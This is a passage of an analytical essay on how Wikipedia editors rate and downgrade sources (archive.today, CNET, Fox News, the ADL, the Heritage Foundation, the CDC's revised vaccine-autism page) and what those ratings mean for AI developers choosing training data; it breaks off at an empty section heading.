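Dating a decline therefore depends on archives, which can also become unreliable. The site archive.today, which has no connection to the Internet Archive, saves copies of web pages at users' request. Its operator is anonymous. In January 2026 people noticed that its CAPTCHA page, where visitors prove they are human, contained code that made their browsers send repeated requests to a small blog. The blog's author, Jani Patokallio, had investigated in 2023 who ran the archive. Visitors were unknowingly taking part in a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many computers flood a website with requests to overwhelm it.

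Wikipedia editors began discussing the code on 5 February and opened an RfC two days later, as Mitchsavl reported in *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* (2026). More than 200 editors took part. The attack was a good reason not to send readers to the site, but it had no bearing on whether the saved pages were accurate. On 18 February, evidence emerged that the operator had altered some of those pages, putting Patokallio's name in place of an alias the operator had used. The RfC ended on 20 February with a consensus to deprecate archive.today, remove links to it and eventually blacklist it.

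English Wikipedia had about 695,000 links to archive.today on some 400,000 pages. Most pointed to copies of articles that editors had cited, so readers could still check a claim after the original disappeared. Editors who wanted to keep archive.today argued mainly that it held the only surviving copies of some sources. Others valued it for getting around newspapers' paywalls, according to heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of links*.

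The closing statement, quoted in The Times of India's *Wikipedia blacklists website that hijacked users' computers to run hacking attack*, answered that editors could replace most of the links by linking to the original page if it was still online, using another archive, or citing something that needs no archive, such as a printed work. But 3DTested's *wikipedia officially blacklists all links to archive today* gives an estimate that 15% of the links were irreplaceable. That would be about 104,000 links, so the objection had substance even though most of the links were replaceable.

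After the decision, the editor VampaVampa complained that the RfC had closed just over seven hours after the report of tampering, and that there was only one known case, in unusual circumstances. Mitchsavl's dates suggest a gap of about two days, which is still short for a decision on this scale. Mitchsavl replied by citing the earlier RfCs about the site and the operator's history of bad conduct. Mitchsavl had argued to another critic a few days earlier that an operator willing to alter pages over a personal dispute could alter many more with an automated tool.

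Nobody showed that archive.today had altered more than a tiny share of its copies, but Mitchsavl's argument is still stronger for an archive than it would be for a newspaper. Editors could keep trusting CNET's articles from 2015 because Red Ventures had no part in writing them. Archive.today's operator, however, could have changed its 2015 copies at any time since, so a rating that drops only from a known date would not protect against those changes.

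This also weakens a plan some editors discussed during the RfC, to copy pages from archive.today onto Wikipedia's own platform and strip out the code. Copying would prevent later tampering but preserve any changes the operator had already made.

Other archives have different weaknesses. WebCite, an archive for pages that scholars cite, was offline from October 2021 to June 2023 and no longer accepts new pages. A website can also recognise an archive's crawler and show it different text from what readers see. Many publishers now block crawlers. *Help save Internet Archive's Wayback Machine by signing this petition* (Sandlin, 2026) cites a count of 23 major news sites that block the Wayback Machine's crawler. Techdirt's *wayback machine* reports that more than 340 local news sites in the United States also limit the Internet Archive's access.

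Major publishers did this because they feared AI companies would take their articles from the archive as training data. Many of the local sites belong to large chains, including two owned by the hedge fund Alden Global Capital. Newspapers with such owners have tended to lose reporters. Publishers who fear AI training are therefore removing some of the evidence that AI developers would need to date a decline.

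A developer could guard against tampering by comparing copies from at least two archives that different people control. Its own old crawls would also be useful for comparison if it had kept them unchanged. When VampaVampa questioned the tampering at archive.today, another editor pointed to archived copies of the altered pages.

### Getting a rating back

CNET has since changed owners again. Wikipedia's perennial sources list dates the purchase by the publisher Ziff Davis to August 2024, while EncycloReader dates it to 1 October, presumably because the companies agreed the sale before completing it. Wikipedia editors added a note that the reasons for considering CNET unreliable may no longer apply. But the rating was still "generally unreliable" in June 2025, after RfCs in 2024 and 2025.

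Editors lowered CNET's rating from the month Red Ventures bought it because they had reports of what the company did with the site. They did not raise the rating after the sale to Ziff Davis, and they would need similar evidence about the new owner to justify doing so. CNET published rules for its use of AI after the scandal, but those don't show whether it follows them. Better evidence would be a random sample of articles published since the sale, with an error rate close to that of well-regarded technology sites, and signs that advertisers no longer influence reviews. An upgrade should also have its own start date and leave the ratings for the Red Ventures years unchanged, because a new owner doesn't make old articles more accurate.

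A source that drops a bad practice doesn't always get a better rating. Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, seems to have once let anyone edit it, but it says professional staff now write all its articles. Wikipedia editors still have no consensus on its reliability, partly because some lack confidence in its editing. They last discussed it in 2016, so the rating may also reflect a lack of interest in revisiting it.

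archive.today itself is a real case of recovery. Editors blacklisted it in 2013 because of link spam, unauthorised bots that added links to it, and concerns about how its operator ran it. A new RfC overturned that decision in 2016, and the site became the second most used archive across Wikipedia and its sister projects. The spam and the bots were problems with how links reached Wikipedia, and editors could watch for those themselves. But the operator remained anonymous, and ten years of useful service gave editors no way to check whether the saved pages had stayed the same.

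## Fox News, the Anti-Defamation League and the charge of partisanship

CNET and archive.today have no obvious political leaning, so Wikipedia's editors could downgrade them without much argument about politics. They had more difficulty with Fox News, a conservative American news channel and website, and the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a Jewish organisation that tracks antisemitism and extremism. Critics attributed both decisions to the editors' own views. Fox and the ADL now each have a topic-limited rating, which applies only to named subjects.

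### Four reviews of Fox News

Wikipedia editors first discussed Fox News at length in 2010 and decided that it was politically biased but generally reliable. In July 2020 a panel of three administrators found no consensus on whether Fox was reliable on politics and science, and advised caution with its contentious claims on those subjects. Editors had complained that Fox played down the COVID-19 pandemic, spread misinformation about climate change and reported that British cities had "no-go zones" for non-Muslims. Cohen (2020), in *Why Wikipedia Decided to Stop Calling Fox a 'Reliable' Source*, attributes the decision to too many examples of misleading, inaccurate and slanted reporting. Slant alone would not have been a new reason, since editors already considered Fox biased in 2010.

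The main effect was to move the burden of proof from editors who objected to a Fox citation to editors who wanted to include it. The panel told CNN (2020) that those editors would now have to argue for the citation and would probably need a second source. The panel expected little change in most articles, because editors often cite Fox on other subjects.

In July 2022 the editor Andrevan opened another RfC on Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard, covering political and science articles on Fox's website but not its television shows (*Reliable sources/Noticeboard/Archive 385*). Editors who wanted a downgrade pointed to failed fact checks, manipulated images and misinformation about COVID-19. Defenders replied that many of the errors were in headlines, which editors already treat as unreliable, or on talk shows. They also said every news outlet makes mistakes, and one noted that Fox issues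 corrections.

Some of the votes had little to do with accuracy. One editor accepted that what Fox reported was true but wanted to deprecate it because its sensational presentation pushed readers to the right. Another wanted to upgrade it because it was on a par with the liberal channel MSNBC. Others thought that sorting good Fox articles from bad ones wasted volunteers' time, since anyone who checked a Fox story would find a better source to cite. The closers of the *Daily Mail* discussion had reasoned similarly, and the argument would apply to almost any source with good substitutes, however accurate.

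Andrevan also offered dated evidence of a decline, which editors never had for the *Mail*. *The New York Times* had reported layoffs in Fox's research and fact-checking division before the 2020 election, and the loss of more than a dozen digital reporters after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. A former employee had told The Daily Beast that the new head of Fox's website put the company line ahead of the facts. JPxG, who later opposed the Red Ventures proposal, answered that everyone already knew Fox was biased in its choice of stories. He wanted cases in which it had repeatedly and deliberately published falsehoods.

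JPxG was right to ask for this, since layoffs alone don't show that errors increased. When Andrevan pointed to a long list of examples, JPxG thanked him and joked about becoming the first editor to change his mind in one of these discussions.

KevinL, who closed the discussion in September 2022, found that editors agreed Fox was not "generally reliable". In 2020 they had reached no agreement on whether it was. Too few editors in 2022 supported "generally unreliable" for that rating to pass, so Fox kept its middle rating. KevinL also noted that Wikipedia's guideline gives very little guidance on how reliable a source has to be. Two editors could therefore agree on how often Fox was wrong and still vote differently.

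A further RfC in 2023 lowered the rating for politics. In May 2024 Wikipedia's perennial sources list divided Fox as follows:

| Material | Rating |
|---|---|
| Politics, from November 2020 | Generally unreliable |
| Politics before November 2020, and science | Unclear, additional considerations apply |
| Other subjects | Generally reliable in the past, but no formal consensus in 2023 |
| Talk shows | Not for facts, sometimes for attributed opinions |

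Fox's rating on politics is therefore tied to a date, November 2020, as well as to a topic. The US presidential election took place that month, and Fox then broadcast false claims that voting machines had been used to steal it. The date also falls between the two rounds of layoffs that Andrevan described.

The downgrade covers only politics and science, mainly because editors had found the errors there. One editor remarked in 2022 that every example came from those two subjects. In 2023 many editors said they distrusted Fox on everything, but they reached no agreement. The better rating for Fox's other reporting probably reflects a lack of complaints more than any systematic check.

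The downgrade also does not cover local stations that carry the Fox name. The closer excluded them in 2022, and editors saw no reason to change this in a March 2025 discussion on Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard. One participant estimated that Fox owns only about 20 of its 250 affiliates. Most of the others buy its national programmes but produce their own news. An unregistered user said the stations ran dishonest national segments "all the time" but gave no examples. If a station's website republishes a national Fox article, editors would probably apply the lower rating to that article. A program that looked for the word "Fox" in a site's name would penalise many newsrooms for reporting they had no part in.

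Editors also use topic-limited ratings where politics plays no role. They trust the US government's Geographic Names Information System for the names and locations of places, but not for what kind of place each one is. HuffPost, a liberal news site, has a fairly good rating for its staff's non-political reporting, but editors have no consensus on its political coverage. They think the site has become more reliable since 2012, which is a rare recorded case of improvement.

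These ratings fit a source better than a single grade does, but someone has to decide which subject each article belongs to. One editor in the 2022 discussion had no problem with Fox's coverage of space telescopes and worried only about subjects where science and politics meet, such as climate change and COVID-19. An AI developer would need a classifier to sort millions of articles this way, and it would probably make most of its mistakes on these mixed subjects, where the right rating matters most.

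### Three questions about the ADL

In April 2024 Wikipedia editors began a review of the ADL that lasted two months and drew about 120 participants. They asked separately about its reliability on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, on antisemitism, and in its database of hate symbols. In June the closers gave a different answer to each question:

- On the conflict, the ADL was generally unreliable, including when it labelled pro-Palestinian activists antisemitic.
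- On antisemitism, it was roughly reliable as long as Israel and Zionism were not involved.
- The database was reliable for whether a symbol exists and for simple facts about it, but not for more complex matters such as its history.

The ADL kept its "generally reliable" rating on other subjects, including American hate groups.

Editors who wanted the downgrade said the ADL had changed its method and begun counting some pro-Palestinian protests as antisemitic incidents. They also cited the ADL's use of a definition of antisemitism that critics consider too broad, and statements by its chief executive, Jonathan Greenblatt, that its own staff had criticised. One of the administrators who assessed the discussion saw substantial evidence that the ADL was a "pro-Israeli advocacy group" that had published misinformation about the conflict without retracting it.

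The ADL is biased in the sense that it is an advocacy group. People disagree politically about the definition of antisemitism, and an organisation that states its definition and counts correctly under it has made no factual error. But changing what it counts can still mislead readers. Suppose an organisation records 1,000 incidents one year and 1,500 the next, and 400 of the second year's incidents are of a kind it previously left out. The increase under the old definition was 10%, so a headline about a 50% rise would be wrong even though every incident took place. The uncorrected misinformation is the strongest ground for a downgrade, because it concerns both accuracy and how the ADL handles errors.

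The ADL described the decision as part of a campaign to delegitimise it. More than 40 Jewish organisations protested, including the Jewish Federations of North America and B'nai B'rith International. Dov Waxman, a professor of Israel studies, worried that if journalists also began to ignore the ADL's data, that would be a real problem for American Jews concerned about rising antisemitism. Stephen Harrison, who writes about Wikipedia for *Slate*, replied that headlines had exaggerated the decision, because editors could still cite the ADL on other subjects.

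Harrison is right about the scope, but the exception for antisemitism is narrower than it sounds. Much of the dispute about antisemitism since October 2023 has involved Israel in some way, and editors can't rely on the ADL for that part. The ADL's new counting method also matters most there, so the limit fits the evidence.

The Wikimedia Foundation answered that it does not intervene in how volunteers classify sources. This protects the ratings from organisations with money or political influence, but it also means a source can appeal only to the editors who downgraded it.

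### The Heritage Foundation and the safety of editors

In January 2025 The Forward, a Jewish newspaper, reported on leaked documents that described a plan by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, to "identify and target" Wikipedia editors whom it accused of spreading antisemitic content. The methods included facial recognition software and a database of hacked usernames and passwords, according to Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia Editors Blacklist Heritage Foundation* (2025). Columbia Journalism Review treats the plan as part of a wider conflict between powerful figures on the American right and Wikipedia.

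Editors opened an RfC on 8 January in response to the report. A month later the administrator Dr vulpes closed it with a "rough consensus" to blacklist Heritage's website, so that software blocks links to it. Dr vulpes explained that participants had cited false claims by Heritage about election fraud and misleading work on climate change and drug regulation. They also feared that Heritage could use links to its website to track editors who clicked on them.

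Fear for editors' safety seems to have driven the decision. It explains why the RfC began when it did, since nothing suggests that Heritage's research had become less accurate that month. It also explains why editors chose blacklisting, which Dr vulpes described as both a security measure and a judgement of reliability. The complaints about accuracy alone might have justified a "generally unreliable" rating, but they would not normally lead editors to block every link.

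Several editors who spoke to Jewish Journal disliked the outcome. One saw no evidence that Heritage had tried to unmask anybody. Another called the blacklisting "a little retaliatory" but thought Heritage was partly to blame. A third complained that editors freely cite the Southern Poverty Law Center, a liberal civil rights group, but apply stricter rules to Heritage. That editor would have preferred to cite neither directly.

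If the threat was real, protecting volunteers was a good reason to block the links. But the danger comes from clicking on them, and training a language model on a stored copy of a Heritage report puts no editor at risk. An AI developer should therefore ignore the blacklisting and look only at the evidence about accuracy. In the archive.today case, by contrast, editors found altered pages as well as an attack, and the alterations would matter to a developer too.

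### Is the list politically slanted?

Conservative critics have long argued that Wikipedia editors rate sources by their politics, and in 2025 they made the site's perennial sources list a main target. The Media Research Center, a conservative group that monitors the press, called it a blacklist of conservative outlets. The *New York Post* cited the group in an editorial urging technology companies to block Wikipedia. Larry Sanger, a Wikipedia co-founder who later became a harsh critic of it, has called for ending source blacklists. The Washington Examiner's *Wikipedia and legacy media compete to out-bias each other* supports Sanger and argues that newsrooms also treat information from the right with more suspicion.

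Politicians have taken up the complaint. In August 2025, Republicans on the House oversight committee asked the Wikimedia Foundation for records about organised attempts to manipulate articles, including information that could identify some editors. In October, Senator Ted Cruz wrote to the Foundation about ideological bias on Wikipedia, including in how it treats sources. Neither inquiry could directly change a source's rating, because the Foundation doesn't set the ratings, but volunteers may be less willing to take part if they expect Congress to request their names.

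*How Wikipedia Launders Regime Propaganda*, an essay by Ashley Rindsberg, makes the argument in the most detail, sorting the ratings by political leaning. Editors rate CNN, *The New York Times* and NPR as generally reliable, as well as left-wing magazines such as *Jacobin* and *The Nation*. They rate The Federalist, the Washington Free Beacon and Fox's political coverage as generally unreliable. The essay overstates the pattern in places. For example, it lists HuffPost as reliable, although editors have no consensus on its political reporting.

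Defenders point out that editors rate *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Times* and *The Daily Telegraph* as generally reliable, although all three have conservative opinion pages. Editors have also deprecated Occupy Democrats and The Grayzone on the left, and they consider AlterNet and Daily Kos generally unreliable. These examples disprove the claim that editors approve only of the left, but not the milder charge that a conservative outlet needs a cleaner record than a liberal one to get the same rating.

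The Wikipedian's *The Right's War on Wikipedia* (2025) answers that the attack on Wikipedia is a repackaged attack on journalism. Many of the critics have a stake in the ratings, because editors consider both the Media Research Center and the *New York Post* generally unreliable on politics. As with the *Mail*'s critics, that is a reason to check their examples but not to dismiss them. The same applies to critics of Fox such as CNN, which has a commercial interest in Fox's reputation. Editors argued about this in July 2020 on Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard, *Reliable sources/Noticeboard/Archive 303* (2020). One thought they should not cite CNN for unflattering news about a direct competitor. Others replied that such a rule would rule out almost any news organisation's reporting on another.

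*Biased Wikipedia Hurls Brickbats at Fox and Newsmax* (Graham, 2025) makes a related complaint about Wikipedia's articles on news channels. The article on Newsmax, a conservative channel, quickly turns to its politics and to defamation lawsuits, and Graham finds the articles on CNN and MSNBC much kinder. That may be because Newsmax has been sued more. But the process is also somewhat circular, because editors write the article about an outlet mostly from sources they have already approved.

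The editors' discussions contain better evidence for the charge than the totals do. In 2021, on Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard, they debated whether to deprecate The Daily Wire, a conservative website (*Reliable sources/Noticeboard/Archive 358*, 2021). Valjean, who opened the request for comment, argued that sources that fully backed Donald Trump must contain lies because they defended his. Valjean was inferring inaccuracy from politics, and was also partly wrong about the politics, since another editor, Buffs, produced Daily Wire articles that called Trump a liar and deeply irresponsible.

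Other participants cited a report by the broadcaster NPR that The Daily Wire's articles did not normally include falsehoods but left out facts that didn't suit conservatives. One editor thought this alone made the site generally unreliable. By that standard, many partisan left-wing magazines would be unreliable too, yet editors rate *Jacobin* as "generally reliable but biased". But other editors listed specific false stories, and The Daily Wire was not deprecated, so the weakest arguments did not decide the outcome.

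### Who is left to vote

When people on the losing side of a dispute leave, later decisions can also change. In *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss*, the political scientist Steinsson (2023) traced how English Wikipedia became more accurate over time. Wikipedia's neutrality rules were vague enough to support different readings. Editors who wanted articles to reject pseudoscience and conspiracy theories plainly won early disputes, which encouraged them to stay. Their opponents became discouraged and left, or Wikipedia removed them. This made the next dispute easier for the remaining editors to win.

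Suppose 60 editors are on one side and 40 on the other, and a tenth of the losing side leaves after each defeat. After five defeats, about 24 of the 40 remain, so the majority has grown from 60% to 72% without anyone changing their mind. An editor closing a later discussion would find a much clearer consensus, even though the evidence might be no stronger.

Steinsson considers the result an improvement, and for subjects such as medicine it probably was. An encyclopedia doesn't need to balance editors who accept the evidence on vaccines with editors who don't. But Steinsson's "pro-fringe camp" includes editors who were more supportive of conservatism as well as those who supported conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. If conservatives who were good at spotting errors left along with the conspiracy theorists, later discussions lost some of the people most likely to notice a weak case against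 a conservative source.

However, the remaining editors do not act as a bloc. In 2022 they declined to rate Fox generally unreliable, and many who had a low opinion of it voted to keep its existing rating. A closer can also side with a minority that has the better case, but only if an editor who would argue that case is still there.

### Unequal accuracy or unequal standards

Editors might rate conservative outlets lower because those outlets make more errors, or because editors judge those outlets' errors more harshly. Counting ratings can't show which explanation is right, since both would produce the same list.

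One way to tell them apart is to compare outlets of the same kind on opposite political sides. The perennial sources list includes both the conservative Media Research Center and the liberal Media Matters for America, which monitor the press. Editors rate the first generally unreliable and the second marginally reliable. Some editors believe the Media Research Center publishes fabricated information, which would justify the difference, but they are judging from examples. *Jacobin* and the conservative magazine *National Review*, on whose reliability editors have no consensus, would make another good pair.

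For each pair, researchers could give a random, blinded sample of articles to fact-checkers from both political sides. The checkers would need to apply the same written threshold to every article, such as a false statement that changes the main point and goes uncorrected for a month. If they found serious errors in 2% of *Jacobin*'s articles and 8% of *National Review*'s, the gap in ratings would look fair, but if they found 4% in both, editors would need to explain the gap.

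A single pair could be a fluke, so the study would need many. Suppose researchers found 20 pairs with equal error rates but different ratings. If editors applied the same standard to both sides, the conservative outlet should have the lower rating in about half of the pairs. The probability of it having the lower rating in 15 or more would be only about 2%.

Blinding would be imperfect because readers can often guess an outlet from its subjects and vocabulary. Researchers could avoid this problem by testing the editors themselves. They could write a file of errors and corrections, attach a liberal outlet's name for half of the editors and a conservative outlet's name for the rest, and ask everyone for a rating. Any consistent difference between the groups would come from the name. Khan and colleagues similarly swapped outlets' names on news articles to test language models.

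Researchers should also look at how often editors review each outlet, because every review is another chance to downgrade it. If each review had a 20% chance of wrongly downgrading a sound source, and nobody reversed the mistake, the source would have a 59% chance of being downgraded after four reviews. Editors held four major reviews of Fox. A 2019 proposal to rate CNN unreliable or deprecate it ended early because it had no chance of passing, according to Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard, *Reliable sources/Noticeboard/Archive 307* (2020). After the 2020 Fox decision, some editors suggested reviewing CNN and MSNBC more carefully. Fox may well have deserved more scrutiny than they did.

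Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran a partial version of this kind of test on social media in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*. They studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users around the 2020 US election. Twitter later suspended far more of Trump's supporters than Biden's, but Trump's supporters had also shared many more links to low-quality news sites, even when only Republicans' ratings determined which sites were low quality. The gap in suspensions does not by itself prove bias, because a politically neutral rule against sharing such sites would still have penalised more conservatives.

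This makes unequal accuracy a plausible explanation for at least part of the gap in Wikipedia's ratings, though unequal standards could also contribute. The study's raters judged news sites by name, so they may have favored familiar ones, and the study did not include Wikipedia's editors.

Ratings from politically mixed panels are another partial check. Ad Fontes Media has left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning analysts score articles. Its *Fox News Website Bias and Reliability* gives the Fox website 33.87 out of 64 for reliability, which falls in a middle category, "Generally Reliable/Analysis OR Other Issues". This is more favorable than Wikipedia's current rating of Fox on politics, but the score covers the whole website, and Wikipedia editors also rate Fox's other reporting higher. A fair comparison would need scores for only the political articles of Fox and of a liberal competitor.

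## The CDC's vaccine page and the problem of a changed official authority

When Wikipedia editors downgraded Fox News as a source on politics, they could tell people to cite another news outlet. It is harder to replace a government agency that doctors, journalists and other reference works treat as the standard. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) is the main public health agency of the United States, and for years it told parents on its website that vaccines do not cause autism. On 19 November 2025 it published a new page disavowing that claim. A language model trained on both versions has learned conflicting answers from the same trusted source.

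### What changed

The table compares the December 2024 version of the CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* page with the new one. MMR is the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella, and DTaP protects against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough.

| Subject | Old page | New page |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | Studies have shown no link between vaccines and autism | "Vaccines do not cause autism" is not an evidence-based claim |
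| MMR | Studies and an expert review found no increased risk | Reviews found strong evidence of no association, but only from observational studies, which have flaws |
| DTaP and other infant vaccines | No separate discussion | No studies show that they do not cause autism |
| Ingredients | No link with any ingredient | Aluminium needs more research |
| Heading | "Vaccines do not cause autism" | The same words, with an asterisk |

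Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime opponent of vaccines, personally directed the change, according to Fortune (2025). No new research prompted it. Katelyn Jetelina, an epidemiologist who had advised two CDC directors, wrote that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees the CDC, forced the agency to publish the text and presented no new data (*One of CDC's final blows. And what it means for you*, Your Local Epidemiologist).

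The agency's own experts seem to have had no say. Debra Houry, formerly the CDC's chief medical officer, said its scientists took no part in the decision, according to *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*, an article from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Houry had resigned that August, but officials still at the agency told reporters the same thing, according to *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based* (2025), an article by the fact-checking site FactCheck.org.

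HHS's communications director, Andrew Nixon, called the new page a "common-sense update" that reflected the department's commitment to transparency and "gold standard science". Axios (2025) reported that he did not answer questions about who was involved.

The asterisk came from a political bargain. Senator Bill Cassidy, a doctor who chairs the Senate's health committee, had backed Kennedy's nomination after Kennedy promised, among other things, to keep the CDC's statements that vaccines do not cause autism. Kennedy's department kept the heading but contradicted it in the text below. According to a footnote still on CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* in April 2026, the heading remained only because of an agreement with the committee's chair.

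That footnote is no longer on the page. *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement* (Funk, 2026) reports that the department altered the page in July 2026 and that Cassidy said he would support the president's nominee for CDC director. In a September 2026 copy of the CDC's *Autism and Vaccines*, the asterisk leads instead to a note that scientists have not found the root causes of autism, and the rest of the text is the same as in April. The department promised to add results from its own research into autism's causes, but *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reports that by August this research had produced no evidence of a link with vaccines.

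This makes the page awkward for a search system that splits documents into short passages. One passage could contain the heading and another the claim that the heading has no basis, so a model could accurately cite the CDC for either position.

### The evidence on vaccines and autism

Researchers have tested several versions of the claim that vaccines cause autism. The first concerned the MMR vaccine and followed a fraudulent study by the British researcher Andrew Wakefield that its journal later retracted. The next concerned thimerosal, a preservative that contains mercury. Later versions concerned the number of vaccines and aluminium, which manufacturers add to some vaccines to strengthen the immune response.

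Much of the evidence comes from cohort studies, in which researchers follow large groups of children and compare those with different exposures. In case-control studies, they start with children who have autism and compare their past vaccinations with those of other children. Results include:

- MMR: a 2019 study of more than 657,000 children found no link with autism, as Scientific American's *CDC Vaccine Website Promotes Antiscience Claims of Autism Ties* reports.
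- Aluminium: a July 2025 study used individual records for more than 1.2 million Danish children and found no association between the amount they received from vaccines and autism.
- Number of vaccines: a 2013 CDC study counted antigens, the substances in vaccines that provoke an immune response. Children with and without autism had received the same total amount in their first two years.
- Thimerosal: nine studies that the CDC funded or carried out after 2003 found no link.

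Susan Kressly, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, says researchers have done more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, covering over 5.6 million people in seven countries.

A large study can show that a risk is small, though no study can show that it is exactly zero. Suppose researchers follow 600,000 vaccinated and 30,000 unvaccinated children, and 1% of the unvaccinated children develop autism. If the vaccine raised the risk by a fifth, to 1.2%, the study would have about an 87% chance of detecting it. When many such studies in different countries find no increase in risk, a substantial effect becomes very unlikely.

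The new page's main objection to the MMR studies is that they are observational, meaning that researchers did not randomly assign who got the vaccine. Families who refuse vaccines may differ from other families in ways that affect how often doctors diagnose autism, so the objection has some merit in principle. But a new randomised trial would be unethical because it would mean withholding an effective vaccine from thousands of children.

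The evidence for a link is much weaker. The page cites a 2014 study that compared the rise in autism diagnoses with the rise in aluminium from the vaccine schedule. This is an ecological study, which compares broad trends without checking whether the children who received more aluminium were the ones who developed autism. Anything else that became more common over the same years, such as home internet access, would also correlate with autism diagnoses.

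The page also mentions a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome, an autism-related diagnosis, for each extra milligram of aluminium. That figure comes from a supplement to the 2025 Danish study and covers only children born between 2007 and 2018. The journal's editor-in-chief pointed out that the study's secondary analyses included more than 540 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about 27 would look significant by chance even if aluminium had no effect, and roughly half of those would point towards harm.

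### Was the old page too confident?

The department's best argument is about the individual vaccines given to infants. The department says the CDC broke the Data Quality Act, a law on the quality of information federal agencies publish, by making a general claim that its own reviews did not support. In 2012 the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the government, judged the evidence "inadequate to accept or reject" a causal link between autism and vaccines such as DTaP. Reviews for a federal health research agency in 2014 and 2021 reached similar conclusions.

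These quotations are real, and the old page cited the same 2012 report for the general safety of vaccines without mentioning that finding. "Inadequate" meant too few good studies of that vaccine on its own, not that reviewers had seen signs of harm. Other research covers much of the gap, because DTaP contains aluminium and the 2013 study included its antigens in the total. Still, a more exact heading would have been "Studies have found no link between vaccines and autism", with a note about which vaccines researchers had studied separately.

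A strict rater could therefore mark the old page down slightly for overstating its evidence, but would have to mark the new page down much further. The new page says health authorities ignored studies that support a link, yet it also describes how reviewers examined two such studies and why they discounted them. One, on DTaP, used voluntary reports of side effects and had no unvaccinated comparison group. The new page also dismisses large MMR studies because they are observational, then relies on an ecological study that is even weaker.

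The old page handled an awkward result better. A 2004 CDC study had found that vaccination between the ages of two and three was slightly more common among children with autism. The old page reported this, gave the researchers' likely explanation (special education preschools required vaccination), and told readers how to get the data and check the result.

Critics of the CDC also point to the COVID-19 pandemic. Early in 2020 the agency advised healthy people not to wear masks in public, then reversed this advice in April. It was slow to accept that the virus spreads through the air over longer distances. In September 2020 it posted guidance saying so, withdrew the text within days, and acknowledged this kind of spread in October. Even Jetelina, who defends the agency's scientists, writes that Americans suffered because the pandemic pushed the CDC to its limits, and blames causes including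 old infrastructure, underfunding and political pressure.

It would be inconsistent to downgrade the CDC for its vaccine page but excuse these episodes because the people in charge were more respectable. A fair standard would use the same criteria each time: whether the advice went beyond the evidence available then, whether the agency's experts had reviewed it, and how long a mistake lasted after good evidence appeared. That standard would probably flag the guidance on airborne spread, and at least the confidence of the early advice on masks. The decision not to recommend masks is a less clear case, because there was little direct evidence about their effect on this virus and health workers faced shortages.

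The cases would not carry equal weight under the standard. Scientists were still learning about a new virus in 2020, and the CDC changed its advice as evidence accumulated. In 2025 the department reversed a well-supported statement without new evidence, and the new claim was still online ten months later. The earlier mistakes justify a lower rating for the CDC's 2020 statements about airborne spread. The vaccine page justifies a lower rating for its statements about vaccines from November 2025 until the agency corrects the page. An AI developer who had already made the first downgrade could more easily defend the second against a charge of partisanship.

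### Trusting part of an agency

Several experts responded by withdrawing trust from the whole agency, or from government health information in general. Sean O'Leary, who heads the American Academy of Pediatrics' infectious diseases committee, told reporters that "we can no longer trust health-related information coming from our government". More than 60 organisations, including the academy, signed a statement that vaccines are not linked to autism, ABC 17 News reported. This was a much narrower step than O'Leary's, because it contradicted only one claim.

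Others judged the CDC's website by subject. Jetelina told readers who still used it to avoid its pages on vaccines, reproductive health, environmental science and health equity. She considered data on flu and on viruses in wastewater "good to go" because states and CDC scientists still largely controlled those systems. But she advised the general public to avoid the website altogether, since her own confidence in parts of it came from weekly conversations with friends and colleagues who knew the agency from the inside.

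Developers rarely have that kind of access, but they can use her reason for trusting the flu data. If state health departments collect the figures and publish them separately, a developer can compare the CDC's totals with the states' numbers. A political appointee would find it harder to falsify national figures that fifty states can check than to rewrite a web page.

Experts disagreed about how much of the CDC's autism information to trust. In The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC's inaccurate vaccine claims* (2025), Maureen Durkin of the University of Wisconsin–Madison said that, apart from the vaccine update, most of it was accurate and helpful. Houry said she would not trust the CDC on autism at all. Durkin was judging what the pages contained that week, whereas Houry had seen scientists lose control over what the agency published and may have expected further changes.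 A rating system could reflect both views by keeping the accurate pages at their old grade but having someone check them more often.

Eric Fombonne, an emeritus professor of psychiatry at Oregon Health & Science University, would believe new CDC findings only if the agency announced its analysis plan in advance and then released all the data and code. Readers can apply this test without guessing who wrote the findings. It would guard against the kind of selective reading that produced the 67% figure, because researchers could no longer choose a comparison after seeing the results. The test is less useful for ordinary health advice, which seldom comes with a dataset.

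Fombonne also raised a conflict of interest, saying that Kennedy and others were plaintiffs in litigation over aluminium in vaccines. Kennedy founded Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine group that celebrated the new page as "the biggest health reversal of our lifetime". If officials with a stake in a scientific dispute can rewrite an agency's account of it without involving the agency's scientists, that fits the definition of capture, at least on this subject.

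Some organisations changed the sources they relied on. Within days, the educational website History of Vaccines updated its page *Why Have Vaccines Been Ruled Out as a Cause of Autism?* and explained in an editorial note that misleading claims on the CDC's site had made it necessary to use other authoritative sources. Durkin said that health insurers increasingly followed the American Academy of Pediatrics' vaccine recommendations.

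By July 2026, a dozen states had passed laws to protect childhood vaccine recommendations after federal officials tried to limit them, according to CIDRAP's *Over 400 state vaccine bills, 9 new laws, 2 fed charters*. Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma, by contrast, passed laws requiring reports on the deaths of infants and children to list recent vaccinations. Observers connect these laws to a debunked claim about vaccines and sudden infant death. The protective laws show that American official bodies now disagree with each other, so the rule "follow the official body" no longer gives one answer. They responded to federal vaccine policy in general, though, so they aren't evidence of what legislators thought of the autism page.

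### What the new wording does to readers

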